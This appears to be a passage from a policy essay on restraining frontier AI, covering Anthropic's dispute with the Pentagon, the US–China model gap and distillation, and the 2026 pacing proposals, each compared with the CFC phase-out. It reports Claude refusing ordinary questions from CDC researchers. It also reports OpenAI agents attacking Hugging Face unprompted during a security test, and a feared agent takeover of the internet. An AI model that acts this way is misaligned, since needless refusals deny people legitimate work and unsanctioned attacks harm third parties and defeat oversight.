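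The majority in Washington asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and resolved unclear points of law in the government's favour because national security was involved. Its evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic had since fixed the problem. The majority reasoned that the way Anthropic trained Claude could still constrain the military, even if the company never touched the model again.

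This reasoning has some force. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and nobody can predict every refusal. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in California that the same is true of every large AI model, so this unpredictability cannot explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law also required the supplier to be malicious.

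The courts disagreed about motive partly because Michael's memo supports both readings. He wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms of service, and grew again when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Under Lin's ruling, the Pentagon can end its contracts with a company that keeps its limits and criticises the government, but the government cannot then punish the company for the criticism. The Washington ruling is more worrying for other developers because the majority allowed the Pentagon to exclude a company for its limits alone, even if the company does not publicise them. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with military needs.

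Supporters of the Pentagon see this as a proper use of the law. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology." Switching vendors would remove most of that uncertainty, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do so, but some would remain because the Pentagon also depends on contractors that use Claude. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that weapons developers make up the military's supply chain, so a model they could not use for weapons was a risk to it.

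Michael also said that Anthropic banned the use of Claude for weapons development and "battlefield management." Those bans would be much broader than the two that the talks had failed over. He may have been describing older or commercial terms, since Lin found that Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its other restrictions.

Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's anonymous blog post *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A Trump-aligned think tank opposed the request and cited Anthropic's warnings about the dangers of frontier AI, according to Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026). The government filed its opposition on 18 November. The court had not decided two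 days later, but Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expected it to grant the request because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

### What it cost to keep the limits

Nine months after the ultimatum, Anthropic still had both limits and had become a public company. Its share sale on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in a stock-market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian newspaper report that draws on Reuters and Al Jazeera. That is about 400 times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but no court has confirmed that figure.

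So a company can keep limits that a military customer rejects, at least if it has plenty of other customers. But Anthropic never felt the full effect of the government's measures, because Lin suspended the broadest ones on 26 March, a month after Hegseth announced them. A ban on Claude in Pentagon contracts remained. When the Washington court refused in April to suspend that ban too, it described the harm as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company," according to MeriTalk. A smaller developer, or one that earned most of its revenue from defence, might have had to give in.

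Anthropic also had a model the government wanted. In April it announced Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Senior White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. The Pentagon would not accept Anthropic's limits because the company's technology was strategically valuable, and the rest of the government did not want to do without the company for the same reason.

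The limits did much less to restrain the military. On the day Trump and Hegseth announced their measures, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon with AI. In an internal memo that the press later published, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater," although he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract. Anthropic's refusal had a clearer effect on which company supplied the military than on what the military could do.

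Security work had weakened Anthropic's limits even before the ultimatum. The company had given the Pentagon looser terms than its commercial customers, and then gave up most of the remaining restrictions in the negotiations. Other suppliers have seen what happened when it refused to give up the rest. Trade associations of government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without warning. If suppliers respond by never proposing limits, there will be no public dispute to reveal it.

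The dispute concerned how one customer could use a finished model. It did not test whether a military customer would accept limits on training or releasing models, which most proposals for restraining frontier AI involve. The government has shown that it can impose such limits for security reasons, as it did in June when it made Anthropic take two models offline.

### Military specifications for CFC-113

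The American military was an obstacle to restraint in the CFC case too. It required its suppliers to clean circuit boards with CFC-113, so manufacturers could not use other cleaning methods on military orders. Factories that made both military and civilian boards had a reason to use CFC-113 on all of them. In 1987 the NRDC used EPA data to publicise the country's largest CFC emitters, including the US Air Force, AT&T, IBM and General Motors.

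The Pentagon changed its position within a few years. From 1988, according to Andersen and colleagues, it and the services listed everything they used that depended on ozone-depleting chemicals and worked with contractors to replace them. The Pentagon and the EPA agreed to eliminate the chemicals from weapons systems as soon as technically and economically feasible. The EPA also set up an industry cooperative with the telecommunications companies AT&T and Nortel to find replacements for CFC-113 in electronics and aerospace. The armed forces, the EPA and industry tested the alternatives, and the military dropped specifications that had required the old chemicals. Stephen Andersen was joint chair of the Pentagon committee that approved the alternatives.

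The military then helped spread the change. Pentagon officials recruited counterparts from seven countries, including West Germany and Britain, and obtained NATO's support for the phase-out before extending the cooperation to the Soviet Union. An Air Force expert also worked with the chairman of a fire-safety standards committee to end the release of halons, fire-extinguishing chemicals that destroy ozone, in testing and training. Those uses accounted for 90% of halon emissions. Countries agreed to stop halon production in 1994, two years earlier than for any other ozone-depleting chemical.

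The armed forces could change their minds because they needed clean circuit boards, not CFC-113 itself. Once another method cleaned the boards equally well, they lost nothing by switching. Treaty limits would also shrink the supply of CFCs, so a military that wanted to keep its equipment working had a reason to help find substitutes. In Anthropic's case, the Pentagon's concern for its supplies had the opposite effect. The Pentagon could avoid Anthropic's limits by excluding the company, but changing suppliers would not have avoided a treaty that bound all the main CFC producers.

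Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause now works much like the old cleaning specification, because a supplier that rejects its terms cannot sell to the Pentagon. Testing could settle the dispute over the ban on autonomous weapons, as it did with the CFC-113 requirement, if trials showed that a model was reliable enough or persuaded the Pentagon that none was. Tests cannot settle the dispute over surveillance, because Amodei objected to what the law allows. Congress could settle it by making the mass surveillance he described illegal. The Pentagon could then keep its clause, which would no longer permit that use of any company's model.

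## Would an American slowdown give China the lead?

AI companies argue against limits at home partly by predicting that Chinese developers will overtake American ones if the Americans slow down. Current estimates put Chinese models roughly three to nine months behind, and suggest that they would be about twice as far behind if they could not follow American work. If so, a moderate American slowdown would shrink the lead without ending it. But the evidence that China depends on American work is much weaker than the evidence for the gap, and even people who accept both estimates disagree about how much of its lead the United States can safely lose.

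### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure the gap as the time since an American company first released a model that scored as well as the best Chinese or open-weight model. The research group Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests into one score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a similar index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Britain's AI Security Institute compared only hacking skills, using 70 set tasks and simulated attacks on networks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* also compares only hacking skills, using an Epoch AI index.

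| Measured by | Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AI Security Institute | Open-weight and closed models, hacking only | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Open-weight and closed models, hacking only | Later in 2026 | 6–7 months |
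| Raschka | Open-weight and closed models | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so comparing open with closed models gives nearly the same gap as comparing Chinese with American ones. By Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed models, twice as far behind as its Chinese rival.

The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 4 November and matched a model that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December Raschka's count had risen to 93 days, but only because a month had passed without a better open-weight model.

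These methods count only models that the public can use. In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, put the gap at six to seven months. Its author thinks the true lead is about two months longer, because OpenAI and Anthropic often hold back their best models for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

The gap between American and Chinese models looks larger or smaller depending on the choice of tests. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, it published 35 test results. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. In October Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index so that 60% of the weight came from tests with private questions or hidden answers. The best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader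 to 12, according to ITHome's Chinese news report *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. Some of the earlier closeness probably came from practice on public test questions, though the new index also gives more weight to long practical tasks.

The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford's annual AI Index, reported that the American lead had "collapsed to 2.7%". This widely quoted figure compares scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so the percentage is nearly meaningless. By the usual formula for these ratings, a 39-point difference means that voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

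### How a follower gains

ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. It compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who keeps up with less effort by riding in the leader's slipstream.

ChinaTalk's estimate starts from a calculation by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. That advantage alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead, judging by how much past models improved with more computing power. IFP estimates that distillation lets the Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months, and ChinaTalk adds a little to that figure for other kinds of following. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft reached a similar result, that a gap of three to six months could almost double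 without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

American companies now use more than half their computing power for reinforcement learning and related trial-and-error methods. Distillation lets a follower skip that search and train directly on the solutions that worked. DeepSeek trained one of its small models on 800,000 examples written by its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

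Some people who train models think distillation matters less than this. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model its starting point, and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning, which each lab has to run for itself. The developer suspects that Chinese labs distil because it is cheaper than hiring experts, whom they could find in China. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* looked at what three Chinese companies had used Claude for and called the impact "very mixed." Moonshot denies that K3's gains came from distillation, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to blame copying.

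A follower also avoids paying for failed experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. Much of the rest went to finding out what works. Chinese labs can learn some of those answers from papers, blog posts and conversation. They can also wait a few months and buy the same training data and practice tasks at a much lower price.

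Chinese labs also make their own discoveries, and DeepSeek is known for efficient designs. ChinaTalk doubts that this explains how Chinese labs keep up with American ones, since a lab with more chips can run more experiments and Americans can copy Chinese ideas too. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu, two of the leading Chinese developers, put together.

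Theft of research secrets or of a finished model's parameter file is another channel. Outsiders can hardly estimate how much occurs, because neither the thief nor the victim has much reason to announce it.

Chinese developers use American chips despite the export controls. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported in 2025 that $1 billion worth of banned chips had entered China in a few months. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, lists smuggling as a way around the controls, along with remote use of hardware abroad, which companies can rent without importing it.

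The United States has begun to close several of these channels, an early test of how much China depends on them. Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences against distillation, and on 19 November a Commerce Department rule began requiring licences for some overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, has since missed its November target for GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. The defences against distillation were partly responsible, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing.

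These reports fit ChinaTalk's view, but they rest on anonymous sources, and Moonshot's delay is still a forecast. Z.ai also released a smaller update, GLM-5.4, the same week and claims it performs as well as models three or four times its size.

### A worked example

As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose the American lead is 6.5 months and American developers work at three-quarters of their usual pace for a year. They would make nine months' worth of normal progress in that time.

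| | American progress | Chinese progress | Lead after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's pace does not change | 9 months | 12 months | 6.5 + 9 − 12 = 3.5 months |
| Half of China's progress depends on American progress | 9 months | 6 + (6 × 0.75) = 10.5 months | 6.5 + 9 − 10.5 = 5 months |

People who fear a slowdown assume the case in the first row. Dario Amodei did so when he proposed pacing in September 2026, writing that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead. ChinaTalk assumes something like the second row and concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China.

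Even in the first row, China does not catch up within the year. At that rate it would need 26 months, and in the second row it would need 52. If the Americans stopped completely, China would catch up after 6.5 months in the first case and 13 in the second.

The timing in the second row is slightly too optimistic. Chinese labs learn from models that American companies have already released, so the slowdown would not affect them at once. If the effect took 6.5 months to reach them, the lead would fall to about 4.2 months by the end of the year. It would then recover to 5 months over the next 6.5 months, as Chinese labs had less new American work to learn from.

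A limit on computing power might shorten the American lead less than people expect. IFP estimates that a sixteenfold advantage in computing power gives a 13-month lead, or about three and a quarter months for each of its four doublings. American labs that gave up half their computing power would lose a little over three months of their lead, and labs that gave up a quarter would lose less than a month and a half. These figures hold only if the past relationship between computing power and capability continues.

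ChinaTalk also considers a rule that would let companies keep building models but make them test finished ones for longer before release. If companies waited an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose six months of new models to learn from, so the true gap might hardly change. But Raschka and Epoch AI measure the gap from public release dates, so their figures would show the American lead almost disappearing. Anyone who watched only the public rankings would conclude that the rule had given China the lead.

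### The case for worrying

The margin in this example is no bigger than the uncertainty about the size of the lead. If the lead is really three months, as Raschka's measure suggests, and China's pace does not change, the year of slower work would erase it. A government that wrongly trusted ChinaTalk's figures would find out only after the lead was gone.

China's dependence on American work may also not last, partly because American policy aims to end it. Blocking distillation should lengthen the American lead, but a China that no longer followed American work would no longer slow down when Americans did. On the figures above, the two effects cancel out. If the United States led by 6.5 months and China depended on American work for half its progress, the United States could give up 13 months of progress before China drew level. It could give up the same amount if it led by 13 months and China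 did not depend on American work. The longer lead would still be safer, because researchers can roughly measure a lead but can only guess at dependence.

The controls also have gaps. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign accounts. Companies can hide a model's reasoning, but customers who use the model to write software can still see the code and the steps it took, and Chinese labs can train on those.

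Moonshot has been looking to rent computing power in Europe. Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei to train models on Chinese chips. The consultant Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that 2027 would be "a critical year" for whether this works. If it does, an American slowdown would come just as China became less dependent on the United States.

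A slowdown in one country may also be politically fragile. The damage to rankings and company revenues would show up quickly, while the benefit, accidents that did not happen, would be less visible. If each strong Chinese release brought calls to end the slowdown, the United States might give it up after a year, having lost several months of its lead and gained little safety. ChinaTalk's arithmetic does not account for this risk, because it assumes that the government sticks to its policy.

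The most serious worry is that a small lead could grow quickly once AI does much of the work of AI research. Suppose a lab's pace doubles when its models reach a certain level, and one country gets there 3.5 months before the other. In those 3.5 months it makes seven months' progress at the old pace, so its lead doubles. The country that falls behind just before that point may not get another chance to catch up. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, makes the related argument that distillation can improve a rival's starting position for developing the next generation of models. Anthropic expects AI to be transforming the economy and society by 2028, so in its view the years when a lead matters most are close.

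This worry is a better argument against a long slowdown than against a short one. In both rows of the example, the United States is still ahead after a year, so it would reach the point of faster research first. AI researchers also need chips to run on, and the United States has far more of them. The prospect of AI rapidly improving itself is also one of the main reasons people want to slow down.

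Copying the leader is also a poor way to overtake it. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade his AI division to distil other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, which cites Chinese press reports, he thought that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it difficult to get ahead. As the gap narrows, a follower has less left to copy, so the last months of a lead should be the hardest to close. By then, however, Chinese labs might have the chips and experience to advance without copying.

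### How large a lead is enough

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research centre GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could safely slow down. Many had told her that stricter chip controls would make slowing down more comfortable, but no one had a clear answer. She concluded that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better", and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulation.

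Qian argues that China's engineers, electricity and data would not let it turn a limited American slowdown into a lead. She thinks these strengths are why people still fear that outcome even after good news about the American lead. Of 100 leading Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it is short of chips to use it on. It is supposed to have more data, but Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web, and the gains now come mostly from specialised training data that Chinese labs still buy.

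For a given slowdown policy, the lead the United States needs is the progress the policy gives up to China, plus a margin for error. In the worked example, the slowdown gives up at most three months. Published estimates of the lead differ by several months, so a careful government might add another three. A six-month lead would then be enough, which is about what most of the estimates show. By this standard, the United States could not safely adopt a much longer or deeper slowdown without knowing more about China's dependence.

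That answer will not satisfy people who think every month of the lead has military value. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts". If he is right that every month counts, even a two-year lead would not justify a slowdown.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what the lead would be in, since China could have more AI in its factories while the United States had the better model. He thinks a lead matters only when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example if China could attack American infrastructure and American systems could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but warns that a very large American lead could make Beijing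 think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report that China might then move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development.

China's government may not be trying to build human-level general intelligence. In written testimony to the House committee on China, Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said that its policymakers aim instead to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and government services. The Chinese military does want AI, and according to Wildeford its purchasing documents show that it is using DeepSeek's models. It can do this even though Chinese labs are six months behind, so the current American lead gives Americans a head start on defences but does not keep the technology from China.

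CFC producers faced a simpler version of the problem, because governments could count their output and the producers risked losing only sales to foreign rivals. A company could estimate that loss, decide whether to accept it, and hope to win the customers back with a new product.

An American official considering an AI slowdown has only estimates of the lead over China, which range from three to nine months. The feared loss is military and possibly permanent, and nobody can put a dollar value on it or promise to reverse it. It would also be hard to tell afterwards whether the policy had failed, because officials would have to agree on whether a strong new Chinese model had closed the gap or had only been trained to do well on public tests.

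## The AI companies' calls for limits in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic asked the American government for binding limits on their own work, but they still based their arguments on competition with China. Dario Amodei proposed that American companies slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed, and President Trump cited the same lead as his reason to refuse. By December the companies had a voluntary accord with the White House, and Congress was closer to restricting chip sales to China than to restricting American developers.

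### The September proposals

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Eighteen months earlier it had asked for a voluntary scheme. It had begun to change its position in June with *a blueprint for a federal framework*, in which it encouraged states to pass similar safety laws and asked the federal government to set up institutions that could evaluate frontier models.

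The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), found that OpenAI's June proposal went into far more detail on preemption than on how to measure models, where to set thresholds or who would assess them. This imbalance is only weak evidence that OpenAI mainly wanted to be rid of state laws, because a clause that overrides state law is much easier to draft than a test for dangerous abilities.

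Three days after OpenAI's call, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now helped build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July, during a security test, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

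He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how stronger ones might go wrong. He thought researchers could learn this from current models. If a slowdown gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities, he wrote, they could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second needs the government's help, presumably because competition law stops rivals from agreeing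 to hold back their products.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support, and that OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators. This response came faster than the one DuPont got from its competitors in 1986, but it involved a smaller commitment. DuPont was asking European producers to accept a cap on their sales, while Amodei's rivals had so far promised only to admit evaluators.

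### How the lead over China limits the slowdown

In his essay, Amodei limits any slowdown by companies in democracies to the size of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world." He argued that Chinese developers would take risks with control of their systems that American companies were working to prevent, and that if they got away with it, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

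This limit allows less time than he wants. He had written that researchers could use a year or two, but in November he estimated that the American lead over Chinese models was rarely more than six to twelve months. If American companies may give up only their lead, they cannot slow down for much longer than that. Getting the rest of the time would require a longer lead or a slowdown in China as well.

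He asked for both. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, the essay called on governments to stop selling China advanced chips, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation, so that democracies would keep a lead "as large as possible." These controls would make it possible to slow down without losing that lead, and they would also handicap Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

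Bauschard objects that Amodei fears AI will escape human control, yet describes Chinese AI as an obedient weapon of the state. The objection is only partly right, since Amodei lists loss of control among the dangers of a Chinese lead. It does apply to his military argument, which rests on the assumption that China would build very powerful systems carelessly and still be able to command them.

DuPont's answer to foreign competition was a single limit for all the main producers. Amodei's third step takes a similar approach, but he combines it with controls meant to keep one of the parties behind. DuPont didn't ask for a treaty that would keep its European competitors smaller.

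### Trump's refusal and the White House accord

Trump rejected the slowdown within days, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* reported that he called the whole thing a conspiracy.

Amodei and Trump both start from the premise that the United States must stay ahead, so each can cite the other's evidence. Amodei thinks the country can give up some of its lead for safety, while Trump sees no reason to give up any. For years AI companies had told the government that a few months' lead over China was vital to national security, which made it hard for them to explain why the country could give up a few months.

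Trump's policy on chips is hard to square with his answer. In December 2025 his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then. A government that could not spare any of its lead would not have approved these sales. NDTV attributes the inconsistency to Beijing's ability to restrict the rare earths that American missiles and drones need. Trump weighs the lead in AI against other interests when he deals with China, but he would not weigh it against safety when Amodei asked him to.

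Other Republicans supported the part of Amodei's programme that dealt with China. In November Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, backed adding chip export limits to the annual defence bill. Bessent, whose warning about a Chinese lead Amodei had quoted, told CNBC that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

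On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the president's preferred term for AI. The Associated Press described it as the companies' promise to police themselves. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord has no legal force, and none of these measures limits how fast a company can develop AI. Amodei counts the accord as support for his first step.

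The accord resembles the European Community's voluntary limit on CFCs in 1979, under which European companies went on selling CFCs for sprays.

### The November essay

Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic sold shares to the public. He no longer relied on companies to agree among themselves, and he set out five principles for a federal law.

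| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, test frontier models; the government can block a model that is too dangerous |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent experts work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee |
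| Speed limit | Companies wait 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help to improve later ones |
| Pacing | Companies cannot train or deploy models above set levels of ability unless safety and security have improved to match |

The newest idea is a speed limit, which would make developers wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Suppose a developer finishes a much better model every 120 days, an invented figure, and normally starts using each one immediately to build the next. Under a 60-day wait, the new model could help for only half of that time, and the developer would have to use the older one until then. Under a 90-day wait, the new model could help for a quarter of the time. If the wait were longer than the gap between models, the developer would always be working with tools at least one generation old. The company could still sell the new model during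 the wait.

Amodei wants this law to be a minimum that states can exceed. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes him as opposing broad preemption and any weakening of companies' liability for harm. He asks for more on both points than OpenAI did in June.

Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following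 them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continue during the delay.

A few hours after the essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a statement. They proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become, whereas Amodei would mostly limit the rate of progress. A ceiling on capability is closer to the ozone treaty, which fixed an amount of CFCs for each year. But governments could measure CFCs by weight, and there is no agreed unit for how much smarter than a human a machine is.

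### How much the measures would slow anything

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect of a government-imposed wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. He works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and used its mathematical model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. In the model, full automation of AI research arrives about two months later than it would without the wait, and automation of nearly all office work arrives three and a half to five months later. The second delay is probably longer than the wait itself because the company has to wait again with each new AI model.

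With Anthropic's 14-day wait kept up throughout, the two delays are about two weeks and four weeks. In Lifland's model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research continues while the big training run is on hold, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

These figures are medians with wide ranges and depend on a theory of progress that nobody has been able to test. Lifland also wants a much stronger policy. He thinks the United States should pause AI research soon and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, because making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Still, his ranking of the three measures is more believable than the numbers, because a rule about using new models for research acts on the process that Amodei says is causing the acceleration, while delaying the start of one training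 run mostly doesn't.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a more hostile critique, doubts that outsiders could know the delay had happened, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day the training starts. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, where it listed the delay among the risks to investors. The critic accepts that something moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. New versions of Anthropic's models went on sale ten days before the share sale.

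Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. An index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that afternoon, which forced funds that track them to buy the shares, so it is impossible to know how much the essay contributed to the rise. Investors evidently did not think six weeks would cost the company much.

Embedded evaluators could answer some of these doubts. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in the autumn. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to want that figure published. But thezvi writes that developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they want to protect their trade secrets.

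### Closer to 1986 than to 1988

The AI companies' proposals resemble DuPont's support for a worldwide limit in 1986 much more than its decision in 1988 to stop making CFCs.

In 1986 DuPont admitted that growth in CFCs could not continue safely and asked governments to restrict everyone, but did little on its own. Anthropic and OpenAI have also acknowledged the danger of their products, asked for common rules and made small, reversible changes. No frontier developer has said that it will stop building more capable models. Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing would be "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first.

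The government's role has reversed, however. In 1986 DuPont supported a treaty partly to avoid a tougher American rule. In September 2026 the president wanted fewer limits on AI than Anthropic did. Companies had reason to expect tougher rules later, since state laws were multiplying and the Democrats were about to do well in the midterm elections. But nobody in Washington could credibly threaten them with a federal law that autumn, so fear of regulation explains Amodei's first essay less well than it explains DuPont's 1986 statement.

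The evidence also differs. In 1986 DuPont relied on models like those that outside scientists had published. Amodei could point to one serious incident and to a rate of progress based mostly on Anthropic's own measurements. METR's estimate is a first outside check on that rate, but it doesn't measure the danger.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. In October 2025, a year before the pacing essays, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of seeking this. According to *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), he accused Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering."

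Some of the 2026 proposals would help Anthropic. Testing and auditing cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. A hypothetical cost of $50 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earned $50 billion and 10% for one that earned $500 million. Limits on chips and distillation would hamper Chinese developers, whose models often cost a fraction as much and, according to NDTV, threaten to take customers from Anthropic and OpenAI. A common limit on the pace of development would also tend to keep those two companies in the lead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage."

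Other parts of the programme don't fit the charge. A company trying to capture its regulator would want preemption, which would replace many state laws with one federal rule that it could influence, and would want compliance with that rule to protect it from lawsuits. Amodei asked for neither. The 60 to 90 day wait would hurt the leading developers most, since they gain most from deploying their newest models. Hampering Chinese companies may also bring less commercial benefit than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that revenue American developers lost in a slowdown would not necessarily go to Chinese ones.

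Albergotti, who covers the industry, thought that Clark and Amodei sincerely believed what they said about the risks. He may be right, but sincerity does not settle whether their proposals are regulatory capture. DuPont's scientists were sincere about ozone in 1986 while the company expected to make money from the treaty, and the ozone layer needed protecting either way. The useful test of capture is whether a rule reduces the harm by as much as its supporters claim. On Lifland's estimates, a waiting period does better on that test than a delayed training run.

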